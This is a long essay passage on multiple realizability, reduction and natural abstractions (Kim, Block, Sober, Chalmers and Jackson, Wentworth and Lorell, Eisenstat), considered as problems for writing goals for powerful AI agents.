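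Millikan's objection to Fodor makes this problem worse. She denies that there could be a single empirical science of human, Martian and robot psychology. If all three satisfy the same functional definition, they are alike in the ways it requires, but those similarities need not have a common explanation, so we may have no reason to expect others. This is a problem for people trying to finish writing a goal, because they would have to infer what pain is like in unknown creatures from what it is like in known ones. A finished goal would not depend on that inference, since it would already apply to the right things. Generalizing about cats is easier, because their common ancestry is a good reason to expect the next cat to be like the others.

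Putnam's functional hypothesis would replace the list with a rule that counts anything with the right machine table. The rule would cover silicon and Martian slime without naming them. Since physical facts and laws fix how a system's states lead to one another, the rule could in principle be part of a goal over physical histories. But someone has to write the table, and Putnam describes working out his hypothesis in detail as a utopian task. He also notes that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some description, so the goal would have to specify which ways of dividing a system into states are legitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam later argued that systems in different computational states can share a mental state. If so, the goal would need a list of machine tables, and that list might be open-ended too.

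## The reductionist replies

Temperature, like pain and money, takes physically different forms, yet physicists define it with one short rule. Reductionists use this example to argue that Putnam and Fodor gave up on physical definitions too early.

### One definition for gases, magnets and light

Ernest Nagel gave the standard account of reduction in *The Structure of Science* (1961). As Block summarizes it, a higher-level theory reduces to a lower-level one if its terms have definitions in lower-level terms (the bridge laws), and if those definitions and the lower-level laws together explain the higher-level laws, at least approximately.

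If you heat a sealed container of gas, the pressure rises in proportion to the temperature. Mechanics has no term for temperature. But if a gas consists of small molecules bouncing off the walls, Newton's laws imply that

pressure × volume = ⅔ × total kinetic energy of the molecules

Add the bridge law that temperature is proportional to the mean kinetic energy of a molecule, and the law about heated gases follows.

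The bridge law that equates temperature with the mean kinetic energy of molecules was made for gases. In a solid, the atoms vibrate around fixed positions, and about half the energy that heating adds goes into the bonds between them. The radiation inside a hot oven has a temperature although it contains no molecules. A row of tiny magnets in a magnetic field also has a temperature, although its energy depends only on which way each magnet points. A goal that defined temperature by this law would miss the radiation and the magnets altogether.

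Physicists have a definition that covers all of these. Let S be a system's entropy, the logarithm of the number of microstates it could be in, given its energy E. Its temperature T then satisfies

1/T = dS/dE

A system is cold if a little extra energy multiplies the number of available microstates by a large factor, and hot if the same energy makes little difference. Here is what the rule gives at fixed volume, with temperature in units of energy:

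| System | Form of the energy | Entropy | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas of N single atoms | motion | (3/2)N ln E + constant | 2E/(3N) |
| Solid of N atoms, not too cold | motion and bonds | 3N ln E + constant | E/(3N) |
| Radiation in a box | electromagnetic waves | constant × E^(3/4) | constant × E^(1/4) |
| 100 magnets, n of them against the field | direction | ln of the number of arrangements | about 1/ln((100 − n)/(n + 1)) |

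The first row contains the old bridge law, since E/N is the mean kinetic energy. For the magnets, suppose that turning one against the field takes one unit of energy and that 25 of them already point against it. One more unit raises their entropy by ln(75/26), or about 1.06. A large gas whose atoms average 3 units each loses only 0.5 of entropy for each unit it gives up. If the two are in contact, moving a unit from the gas to the magnets therefore multiplies the number of microstates available to the pair by about 1.75. Energy will tend to flow from the gas to the magnets, which is what we mean by calling the gas hotter.

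In the 1980s, Berent Enç and Patricia Churchland used temperature to argue that multiple realizability does not block reduction. Temperature is a good counterexample to the inference from "many physical forms" to "no physical definition". A utility function can refer to temperature through dS/dE, the rate at which entropy changes with energy, and it will then apply to materials that nobody has made yet. But this works because every physical system has an energy and a number of microstates. There is no accepted pair of physical quantities that would do the same for pain or money.

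### Jade and pain

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, compares pain to jade instead. Jade's two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, have different molecular structures. Suppose people examined millions of pieces of jade and found every one green, but later learned that all the pieces were jadeite. Their records would be excellent evidence that jadeite is green but no evidence about nephrite, because "Jade is green" is really two laws, one for each mineral.

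In Block's medical version, 50,000 arthritis patients all improve on ibuprofen. Each also has "arthritis or lupus", so if that category supported induction, the same data would show that ibuprofen helps people with lupus. One might object that any category can be split like this, since every emerald is either African or non-African. Kim replies that we have good reason to think African and other emeralds are alike in the relevant ways, so evidence about one group bears on the other.

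Suppose psychologists have established that sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious. That is true because of how human brains are wired. If Martian brains have different wiring, we have no reason to expect the same of Martians. Kim also argues that each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of the physical state that realizes it. If scientists sort things by causal powers, human pain and Martian pain belong in different categories.

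This leaves Fodor with a dilemma. By physical law, a creature is in pain exactly when it is in one of the states on the complete list of pain's physical forms. Kim argues that pain and the list are therefore either both scientific kinds or neither is. If both are, a bridge law can link them and Fodor's objection to reduction fails. If neither is, there is no science of pain in general, only separate sciences of human pain, reptile pain and so on, each of which may reduce to physiology. Kim leans towards the second option.

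Fodor replied in 1997 by distinguishing closed lists from open ones. He also pointed out that jade isn't just whatever looks like jade, because glass treated to look and behave like jade would still be glass. Block thinks neither point helps, and that an open list is an even worse basis for induction than a closed one. Fodor also wrote that only God gets to decide whether there are laws about pains. Loewer (2009) quotes this remark in *Why is there Anything Except Physics* and complains that Fodor wavers between a claim about what we can know and a claim about the world, the second of which Loewer finds "immensely implausible".

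Block himself replies that the items on the list probably have more in common than Kim assumes. His "Disney Principle" is that the laws of nature limit the ways of building something that does a given job. Teacups think and talk in Disney films, but real teacups don't have enough structure to do either. Similarly, any eye needs some transparent material. Natural selection works within these limits, so unrelated species may end up with similar designs.

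Some psychological laws might therefore hold across species. Roger Shepard found that the probability of treating a new stimulus like a familiar one falls exponentially with the psychological distance between them, both for pigeons seeing colours and for people hearing Morse code. Block would expect another evolved creature to show the same curve. In the Second World War, US Air Force dentists noticed that pilots in unpressurized planes felt pain again from old dental work done without a local anaesthetic when the air in their sinuses expanded. Block would not expect the creature to share this oddity. He concludes that being a kind is a matter of degree and depends on what one wants to generalize about.

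Kim's comparison also raises a problem that Block's reply doesn't solve. Someone who wrote a goal about jade before chemists distinguished the two minerals must now decide whether the goal covers jadeite alone, either mineral, or anything with the right look, which would include the glass. More chemistry won't help, because existing chemistry can already define all three. With pain, the author has to choose between states like the human one, every state on the list, and whatever has the same causes and effects. Physics doesn't determine which to choose, and a great deal of suffering could depend on the choice.

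### A separate definition for each structure

Reductionists can accept that pain varies between species and define it one species at a time. David Lewis suggested this in a 1969 review of Putnam's argument. Pain could be one state in humans and another in molluscs, just as a lottery can have a different winning number each week. Kim builds the restriction into the bridge law:

if x has structure S, then x is in pain ↔ x is in state N(S)

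Kim calls this local reduction. A structure can be a species or something narrower. The matching utility function has one term for each structure:

U = −Σ (total time that creatures of structure S spend in state N(S))

where the sum runs over all the structures on the author's list.

Kim requires N(S) to be both necessary and sufficient for pain within creatures of that structure, whereas some philosophers ask only that it be sufficient. He imagines designing a machine with a psychology, and argues that a designer who wants to control both when a mental state occurs and when it doesn't needs a physical condition that occurs exactly when the state does. An agent that is supposed to reduce pain needs such a condition too. If N(S) were sufficient but not necessary, the agent could eliminate every case of N(S) and still leave the creature in pain through some other mechanism.

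Species may be too broad a category, since brains differ between individuals and change with age and injury. Kim replies that neuroscientists look for mechanisms shared by all normal members of a species, and probably have good reason to expect them. He adds that even if individuals varied enormously, each person's psychology would still reduce to that person's neurobiology. Block takes this to the extreme with "Ned-pain-now", the pain of one philosopher at one moment. That might save the philosophical thesis, but a goal with an entry for every brain at every moment would hardly be better than Butterfield's list.

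Block has also asked what the pains of dogs and people have in common that makes them all pains. Kim answers that they share a pattern of causes and effects, and perhaps nothing intrinsic. In that case the goal's author could describe the pattern instead of writing the list.

### Describing the role

In later work, Kim developed this idea into a method called functional reduction. One defines a kind by its causal role, finds the physical states that fill the role, and explains how they do it. A gene, for instance, is whatever passes on inherited traits, and stretches of DNA do this in most organisms on Earth. According to Papineau, the philosopher David Chalmers has long held that learning, memory, genes and life are comparatively easy to explain because we already know what roles they play.

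Block's example is "dormitivity", the property of causing sleep when swallowed. Secobarbital and diazepam both have it, though they differ chemically and work differently. A goal could refer to "anything that causes sleep when swallowed" and leave chemists or the agent to find out which substances do. It would cover drugs that nobody has invented yet, just as Putnam's machine table would cover silicon creatures.

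Things that fill the same role may have little else in common, though. An agent told to stock drugs that cause sleep has no reason to avoid those that also cause cancer, unless the goal mentions cancer. So the role has to include everything the goal's author cares about. Many people would say that pain matters because it hurts, regardless of what it causes. Kim expects anyone who thinks of pain this way to reject every form of reduction.

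"Sleep" isn't a term of physics either, so the goal needs a definition of sleep, and that definition may mention brains or behaviour. The definition of temperature avoids this regress because energy and the number of microstates are already physical quantities. Someone writing a goal about pain would have to keep replacing the terms in a description of pain's role until only such quantities were left. Philosophers dispute whether the physical facts even determine which systems fill a given computational role.

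### Explanations that contain "or"

Fodor objected to long disjunctions because he thought they could not appear in laws. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, sees no good reason for the ban. Suppose a higher-level law says that P causes Q. P has the physical forms A₁ and A₂, Q has the forms B₁ and B₂, and it is a physical law that A₁ causes B₁ and that A₂ causes B₂. The higher-level law follows, and the derivation seems to Sober to explain it. He also points out that ordinary laws can be rewritten with "or". For example, the law that water at a certain pressure boils above 100°C can be rewritten as the law that it boils at 101°C or 102°C and so on. Defenders of Fodor can answer that water boils by the same process at each temperature, whereas the forms of money work in different ways. Sober accepts the difference but doesn't see why it should keep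 disjunctions out of laws.

Sober also defends lower-level detail against Putnam, who thought it made explanations worse. Suppose each cigarette contains one of two carcinogens, one giving smokers a 30% chance of lung cancer and the other 10%. If half of smokers inhale each, the overall risk is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 20%. That figure is an average over the current mix, and it would fall to 10% if every manufacturer switched to the weaker carcinogen. Sober is writing about explanation, but the point also applies to goals, because a powerful agent can change the mix of physical forms that pain or money takes. Regularities that hold today might then fail for the forms the agent brings about.

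Sober dismisses the complaint that the list of physical forms is open-ended. He says that if this means only that we don't yet know all of them, it is irrelevant to whether a science reduces in principle. That is reasonable as philosophy of science, but it doesn't help someone who has to write the list.

A newer objection to disjunctions is that they fail to describe what their members have in common. Sober illustrates this by asking what pineapples and prime numbers share. The answer that each is a pineapple or a prime number is a joke. He regards the objection as a change of subject, because describing a pattern is different from explaining it. A utility function doesn't have to describe or explain a pattern, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

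### How much variety there really is

More recently, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, some reductionists have questioned whether mental states are multiply realized at all. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1999), William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that neuroscientists don't work as if mental states were multiply realized. Neuroscientists study monkey brains to learn what the corresponding areas do in humans, which would make little sense if each species produced the same mental states in its own way. Bechtel and Mundale suspect that philosophers exaggerate the variety by describing mental states coarsely and brain states finely. Octopus and human hunger count as the same state only if one ignores many differences between them. If one ignored as many differences between the brains, the brain states might count as the same too.

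Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that not every physical difference is relevant to multiple realization. Steel and aluminium corkscrews of the same design remove a cork in the same way, but a single-lever corkscrew and a winged one remove it in different ways. By this standard, a silicon brain that copied a human brain neuron by neuron might not count as a second realization of the mind. Rosenberg (2001), in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, describes Shapiro as denying that multiple realization is widespread in nature while trying to protect biology, psychology and the social sciences from the consequences.

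Thomas Polger and Shapiro extended the argument in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). They discuss experiments in which neuroscientists rerouted the visual input of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets learned to see with it. Despite appearances, it is doubtful that the experiments produced the same capacity by a different mechanism, because the rewired tissue developed some of the organization of normal visual tissue and the animals did not see as well as ordinary ferrets.

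These arguments weaken the case for variety, though much of the evidence comes from related species. Monkeys and humans inherited similar brains from a common ancestor, so their similarity is weak evidence about whether a mind could work differently. Species that evolved a capacity independently are a better test, and among these, bees and humans seem to use different structures for memory. Block adds that people's brains implement reading in different ways, and that capacities lost through brain injury often return with a new neural basis, though he concedes that some results challenge this picture of a flexible brain.

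If Shapiro and Polger are right, the list of pain's physical forms on Earth may be short enough to write down. That list would not be enough for a powerful agent, which could build creatures unlike any that evolution has produced. Their standard for what counts as a different form is more useful than their estimate of how common such differences are. Under that standard, the goal's author would define the mechanism and ignore the material, so silicon copies of human brains would count without a separate entry, but creatures with a different mechanism would still need one.

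### Whether a complete physics would settle the matter

Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, argue that someone who knew the position of every particle and all the laws of physics could derive where the water is by reasoning alone, provided they had some further information. They are replying to Block and Stalnaker (1999), who argue in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap* that the person could not. The dispute matters because Chalmers, as Polger explains, takes the lack of such a derivation for conscious states to show that they aren't physical. If there is no derivation for water either, that argument fails.

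Chalmers and Jackson start from four bodies of information:

- P, all the truths of microphysics, including the laws
- Q, what every conscious creature experiences at every moment
- T, the statement that the world contains nothing beyond what P and Q require, which rules out undetectable angels
- I, who and when you are

They claim that anyone who has the concept of water and enough reasoning power could infer from these, with no further observation, truths such as "water covers much of this planet". They include Q to avoid prejudging whether physics alone settles the facts about experience. The first step goes from particles to the shape, mass, composition, movement and appearance of larger objects, and they regard it as mostly a change of scale. Someone who knew all that about every object could then tell which were water.

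This doesn't require a definition of water. They compare it to an example of Edmund Gettier's. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones doesn't own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, yet most philosophers agree that it isn't knowledge. They can tell this from the story alone, even though four decades of work had produced no widely accepted definition of knowledge.

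Block and Stalnaker imagine a woman who doesn't know what water is made of and is given a complete physical theory and a microphysical description of boiling water. She can't deduce that it describes boiling, since for all she knows she lives on a planet like Twin Earth, where the stuff in the lakes is something else. If she learned that the theory was true of the stuff around her, she could conclude that water is H₂O, but that would be an inductive inference from experience. Chalmers and Jackson reply that she lacks only the information in I. That seems a good answer to this example, though it doesn't show that the remaining inference is purely a priori.

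For someone writing a goal, the two sides are closer than they look. Chalmers and Jackson agree that "water" and "life" probably have no precise definition of manageable length, although Jackson is somewhat more hopeful than Chalmers. So even if they are right, their view doesn't provide a formula to write down. It would instead support an indirect utility function, defined by how someone with the concept would classify things given all the facts. They describe a device that could supply the facts, consisting of a supercomputer that stores P, a virtual reality machine that reproduces the experiences in Q, and tools for examining any region of the world. If Block and Stalnaker are right, the goal would also have to specify how this person should choose between rival theories that fit the same facts.

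Chalmers and Jackson make their case only for natural phenomena such as water and life. They are inclined to extend it to mental and social truths, but their argument doesn't depend on that, and they note that truths about money may need separate treatment. They also allow that some concepts may have no definite application in situations very different from the world as we take it to be. Even a judge with complete information might be unable to say whether a future that different contained any pain.

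## The view that higher-level kinds are patterns in the physical world

Anyone who predicts how solid objects behave soon finds the concept of a diamond useful, even though hardly anyone could define a diamond in terms of particles. Some philosophers and AI researchers conclude that the physical world determines which summaries of it are useful. If they are right, any capable modeller will find the same kinds, and someone writing a goal could point to a kind without defining it.

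### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a pattern in some data is real if it permits a description shorter than a list of every bit, whether or not anyone has noticed it. He used the Game of Life as an example. Listing the state of every cell in a 100 by 100 grid takes 10,000 bits. If the grid contains only a glider, 18 bits are enough to specify which of the 16 glider patterns it is and which of the 10,000 positions it occupies. Recognising the glider also makes prediction easier. If the grid's opposite edges join up, the glider will be back where it started after 400 steps, and working that out cell by cell takes four million updates.

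Dennett allowed that the same data can contain more than one real pattern. Two people could attribute different beliefs to someone and both predict most of what that person does, while making different mistakes. There may be no deeper fact about which of them is right. This is a problem for someone writing a goal, since the agent might be using a different pattern from the one the writer had in mind.

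The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a stronger claim, the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critique of the hypothesis, describes it as the view that some fairly low-dimensional summaries capture the information relevant to prediction, and that a wide variety of cognitive systems will converge on using them. For goals, it also matters whether these summaries match the concepts that people use.

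Language is some evidence that different minds pick out the same kinds. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. That is too little information to pick one category out of all the possible ones, so babies must have narrowed the possible meanings to a small set before they heard the word. But babies have similar brains, and an AI might not share their way of dividing up the world. Two models can make the same predictions with completely different internal structures, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell ask when one modeller can be sure that another's concepts contain its own.

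### When one agent's concepts determine another's

They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each build a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models cover two observable things, X₁ and X₂, such as two regions of a gas or two batches of coin flips. Each model also contains latent variables, quantities that the agent infers and never directly observes. The argument uses three conditions:

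- **Agreement on observables.** Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation.** Once you know the latent variable, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂. The latent accounts for everything that connects them.
- **Redundancy.** You can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. Suppose a bag contains two-headed coins and two-tailed coins, and someone draws one and flips it twice. The sort of coin mediates between the flips, because once you know it, you learn nothing more about the second flip from the first. It is also redundant, because you can learn it from either flip alone. Now suppose Alice's latent is the sort of coin, and Bob's is the sort of coin together with the year stamped on it. Bob's latent also mediates, but it isn't redundant, because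 you can't learn the year from either flip. Alice can recover her latent from Bob's by ignoring the year.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂ determines every latent that is redundant over them. They use diagrams that also handle approximation, but the exact case has a short proof. Let Λ be a mediator and let M be redundant, so that M = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). For any fixed value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Since both equal M, M is independent of itself, which is possible only if M is constant for that value of Λ. M is therefore a function of Λ.

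A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it. It is also the largest redundant variable, because it determines all the others. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents over the same observables, each can translate the other's latents exactly into their own.

Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the observables and both use mediators. The main theorem is that Alice can then be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" part follows from the previous result. For the "only if" part, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since anyone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. He could equally use X₂. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

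This doesn't mean that Bob thinks in Alice's terms. If his latent is a complete microstate, the theorem implies only that her concept is a function of the microstate, which supervenience already guaranteed. The claim that Bob will have the concept rests on a less formal argument that agents have two reasons to use natural latents. An agent with limited memory or bandwidth has a reason to keep the smallest summary that still connects one part of the world to another, and an agent that wants its conclusions to survive the loss of any one input has a reason to track whatever many inputs reveal.

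### A gas and 2,000 coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell's standard physical example is a gas at equilibrium in a sealed container, divided into chunks that are small compared with the container but large compared with a molecule. You can estimate the temperature very precisely from any one chunk, which gives approximate redundancy. For example, a cubic millimetre of a gas like helium at room temperature and pressure contains about 2.5 × 10^16 atoms, so their average kinetic energy fixes the temperature to about five parts in a billion. The gas also has approximate mediation because collisions between molecules are chaotic, so once you know the temperature, the detailed motions in one chunk are almost no help in predicting those in a distant chunk.

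In this example, the temperature is useful because of how gases behave, regardless of who is modelling them. An author who could not define temperature could still tell an agent to look for the quantity that every chunk shares and that accounts for the connections between the chunks.

Since real cases are approximate, the theorem has to tolerate error. Wentworth and Lorell measure errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. With two observables, the uncertainty that remains about the redundant variable, once you know the mediator, is at most

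mediation error + 2 × redundancy error

In their numerical example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates between the batches exactly. The majority side is only roughly redundant, because the batches may disagree if the coin is nearly fair. Someone who has seen only the second batch is, on average, 0.058 bits uncertain about the majority in the first. This figure is small because the majority is in real doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, a range that covers about 6% of the possibilities. The theorem then implies that knowing the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority side. The true figure is about 0.04 bits, well within the bound.

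### What noise does

The majority side is nearly redundant but a poor mediator. If the first batch contains 900 heads, the second will probably contain about 900 too, which can't be predicted from "mostly heads" alone. The bias is a perfect mediator, but it can't be determined exactly from any finite batch. Two essays from the summer of 2026 examine how nearly a single variable can satisfy both conditions.

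*Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) starts with a fair bit and a copy of it. If the copy is perfect, the bit is an exact natural latent. If a fresh random bit replaces the copy 1% of the time, the two still share 0.955 bits of information, but two observers who each see one of them can no longer compute anything informative on which they are certain to agree. The essay concludes that exact natural latents are an idealization, since 1% noise is enough to eliminate them.

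Its sequel, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), derives a rule that holds for any latent and any two views. Define Alice's remainder as what Bob's view would still teach her about the latent after she has seen her own, and define Bob's in the same way. Then

sum of the remainders = information the views give about the latent − information the views share + sharing the latent leaves unexplained

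If a copy of a bit is wrong 10% of the time, the bit and its copy share 0.531 bits of information, while the simplest latent that fully explains the connection between them carries 0.873. The difference, 0.342 bits, is the sum of the two remainders, which are 0.171 bits each. For two closely matching, normally distributed measurements, a perfect mediator leaves each observer with a remainder of almost half a bit, and the best compromise leaves each kind of error at about a fifth of a bit.

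The half bit also appears if Alice and Bob each watch a long run of rolls of the same biased die. Adding Bob's run doubles Alice's sample and halves the variance of her estimate, which adds half a bit however long the runs are. The essay infers that an AI's version of any shared concept will differ slightly from ours. For temperature, this is little cause for worry. Combining two cubic millimetres of gas also adds half a bit, but it only reduces the error in the estimate from about five parts in a billion to about four. We can't tell from the number of bits whether the difference matters to anyone's goal.

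### Which kinds qualify

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a given kind corresponds to a natural latent. A diamond looks promising because any small region reveals the spacing and orientation of the crystal lattice, and once you know those, the jostling of atoms in distant regions is roughly independent. A cat is less straightforward. Nearly all its cells carry the same genome, so a small tissue sample is enough to read it, but the cells also share the cat's age, diet and infections, so knowing the genome alone doesn't make them independent. Being an original painting doesn't correspond to a natural latent if a perfect forgery could exist, because then no part of the canvas reveals who painted it.

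Kinds that take several physical forms raise a further difficulty. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* begins by asking what makes the redness of a marker the same as the redness of a car. Each might be a natural latent over the parts of one object. According to the post's theorem, a latent that is approximately natural over a mixture of situations, and stays so when their proportions change, is also approximately natural in each situation separately. The post does not explain how to apply this to redness. The theorem also assumes a single latent over the whole mixture, but someone worried about pain in humans and octopuses needs to know whether such a latent exists.

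Alice and Bob must also divide the observables the same way. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture X₁ and X₂ as separate regions of space or time, though the mathematics allows any division. Someone who splits a photograph into its left and right halves may find different natural latents from someone who splits it into coarse outlines and fine detail. Whoever writes the goal would have to specify the division or expect the agent to choose the same one.

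The theorem also doesn't connect natural latents with what people value. A commenter in the online discussion of *Natural Latents* notes that humans often care about things that typical sensor readings don't come close to determining. Wentworth and Lorell themselves say that people who want to communicate still have to do the hard work of finding out which words refer to which latents. An agent's model might contain thousands of natural latents, and whoever writes a goal would have to identify the right one.

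In an earlier review, *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) argued that there were gaps between the hypothesis and the mathematics. They distinguished the claim that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that a particular mathematical account of redundant information describes those abstractions. They formally proved several of Wentworth's results, but criticized the programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment, and argued that several key claims lacked theoretical support. Wentworth largely agreed, and admitted that he had wrongly assumed natural abstractions would be low-dimensional.

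The 2025 theorem fills part of this gap by proving that natural latents translate between agents, but it doesn't show that natural latents are short. For example, if X₁ is a random string of a million bits and X₂ is an exact copy, the natural latent is the whole string.

### Agents who almost agree

Wentworth and Lorell's own counterexample, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, also uses two such strings. A channel takes in a million random bits and outputs a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about 2^−50, or one in a quadrillion.

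Alice's and Bob's probability distributions differ by only about 50 bits on the standard measure, which is tiny for a system of a million bits. But Alice's natural latent is the entire input string, while Bob's is empty because he thinks there is nothing to explain. Each latent satisfies the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit under its owner's beliefs. So the theorem still holds when mediation and redundancy are only approximate, but not when the agents only approximately agree about observables.

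Commenters on the post doubted that this was a defect. One pointed out that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists divide up the brain, even though the paper contains far less information than a brain. Another argued that Alice and Bob really do live in very different worlds as far as they can tell, and that people and AI systems trained on similar data probably don't differ in this way. The second reply is plausible for ordinary situations but less reassuring for a powerful agent, which might discover regularities that people take for noise, or bring about situations that it and people had never agreed on.

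Wentworth and Lorell suggested several repairs, such as measuring disagreement differently or assuming that both agents look for latents that are natural under a single true distribution. They later proved that one way of constructing natural latents, resampling each observable given the others, keeps the two agents' latents comparable. They call their bound mediocre because it worsens as the number of observables grows.

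### Sensors and goals

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when agents share abstractions, it is almost entirely because they are alike. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera won't form a concept of blue, and a system with unlimited memory needs no concepts because it can treat every case separately.

In the essay's example about goals, an agent sees a board of 6 by 6 pixels, each black or white, and moves a cursor to change their colours. System A scores a point for each black pixel in the top half and each white one in the bottom half. System B scores a point for each white pixel on the outer rim and each black one in the inner 4 by 4 square. If both must use short programs, A will probably develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", while B will develop "rim" and "middle". The essay's challenge is that for any abstraction, one can design an agent that lacks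 it by changing the agent's sensors, constraints or goals.

Wentworth replied that the hypothesis concerns agents with fairly general capabilities. Humans can't see radio waves or infrared, but both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. Differences in goals shouldn't matter much, and he said it would count strongly against the hypothesis if capable agents with different goals failed to converge. An agent could avoid natural abstractions and still be right, for example by simulating everything at the quantum level, but this might take exponentially more computing power. Another commenter observed that if A and B played on the same board, each would need the other's concepts to predict its moves.

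I think the game does little to undermine the theorem but does show a limit to its use. If the starting colours are independent of one another, the only natural latent over the pixels is an empty one. "Top half" is useful only because of A's goal. Some kinds that people value could be like this, in which case an agent that didn't share our values would have no reason to form them except to predict us. But "top half" is very easy to define in terms of pixels, so a kind can be unnatural in Wentworth's sense and still be simple to write into a goal. Naturalness matters when whoever writes the goal can't define the kind and hopes that the agent already has the concept.

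### Who chooses the coarse-graining

Critics who draw on the philosophy of physics argue that even the gas example depends on choices that physics doesn't determine. Counting the microstates of a gas in classical mechanics requires dividing a continuous range of positions and momenta into cells, and classical mechanics doesn't fix the size of the cells. The entropy of the exact probability distribution over microstates never changes, so entropy rises only once someone has grouped the microstates. The critics infer that different observers could group the microstates differently and arrive at different "natural" variables.

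The size of the cells doesn't affect the temperature. Each of the N atoms has three position and three momentum coordinates, so halving the cells' width in every direction multiplies their number by 2^(6N). This adds 6N ln 2 to the entropy whatever the energy of the gas, so dS/dE, which fixes the temperature, stays the same. The laws of motion conserve the energy of an isolated gas, so observers don't choose that quantity either.

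The choice of timescale does matter. For systems that move at random from state to state, Wentworth and Lorell pick a period long enough to scramble part of the state but short enough to preserve the rest, and the preserved part is the natural latent. For example, if a cup of hot coffee sits in a sealed, insulated room, collisions erase almost all trace of how individual molecules were moving within seconds, but the coffee keeps its temperature. After a day, the cup and the room are equally warm, and the coffee's original temperature matters only through its contribution to the total energy. The coffee's temperature is therefore a natural summary for planning the next ten minutes but useless for planning next week.

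This supports a weaker version of the critics' claim. The modeller has to choose how to divide up the world and which timescale to use, but physics then determines which summaries work. The modeller therefore has much less freedom than if any grouping of microstates would do. The critics add that physicists use different theories at different scales, and that the transition between them is not always smooth. For example, ray optics predicts infinite brightness where light rays focus, while wave optics predicts a pattern of fringes. An agent that models the world at one scale may therefore lack the concepts that people use at another.

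### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that all the observables share, but most of what we know about the world applies only to some things. In *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025), the mathematician Sam Eisenstat developed a theory for the more general case, where a variable may be shared by only some of the observables. According to Kirchner's summary in *Elementary condensation* (2026), the theory's claim is that there is a right answer to which concepts are in some data.

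Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains the theory with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and they must fetch every notebook that has a tag matching any of a visitor's questions. The only cost is the amount of text they fetch. Suppose that fluid mechanics and population dynamics each take 100 pages to explain, of which 40 pages are the same introduction to differential equations:

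| Notebooks | Pages fetched for one question | Pages fetched for both |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate notebooks of 100 pages | 100 | 200 |
| One combined notebook of 160 pages | 160 | 160 |
| One of 40 pages on differential equations, and two of 60 | 100 | 160 |

Only the last arrangement does as well as possible on every question the visitor might ask, because it keeps differential equations in a separate notebook. Ordinary compression minimizes only the total length, so it does not penalize one big notebook that nobody can use without reading all of it.

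In the mathematical version, the notebooks become latent variables and the pages become bits. A set of latents is a perfect condensation if, for every set of questions, the relevant latents contain no more information than the answers do. Eisenstat proved that any two approximately perfect condensations of the same material approximately correspond. So two agents who organize their knowledge well enough can translate between their concepts. Natural latents are a simple case of the theory, since any approximate natural latent gives an approximate condensation with about twice the error.

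Demski lists several limits of the theory. Some material has no perfect condensation, even approximately. The theory ignores how much computation is needed, and its rule for fetching notebooks seems artificial. It also takes the list of questions as given. Eisenstat avoids calling these questions, which are the theory's starting variables, "observations", because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. So two agents with different questions are not guaranteed to end up with the same concepts, and a goal about pain would need an agent whose questions depended on pain.

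In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat describes a stricter property, almost perfect condensation, that gives stronger guarantees. In one example, each observation is the sum of the rolls of two dice from a collection of biased dice, so nobody sees a single die's result. If each die contributes to enough observations and the pairings are well spread out, the biases of the individual dice form an almost perfect condensation. Any other condensation that meets the same standard and keeps its latents sufficiently distinct must contain matching variables.

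Eisenstat calls this example somewhat artificial and would like more realistic ones, but these are hard to find. In a picture of a tree, for example, one latent might describe the tree's position and general shape, and smaller ones might describe its branches. The guarantees work best when the large scale is much larger than the small one, but a big branch is not much smaller than a tree. The problem is worse for magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism, because they contain regions of aligned atoms at every size, with smaller islands inside larger ones. Physicists have several methods of coarse-graining such systems, and it is still an open question what the theory implies about how two of these methods are related.

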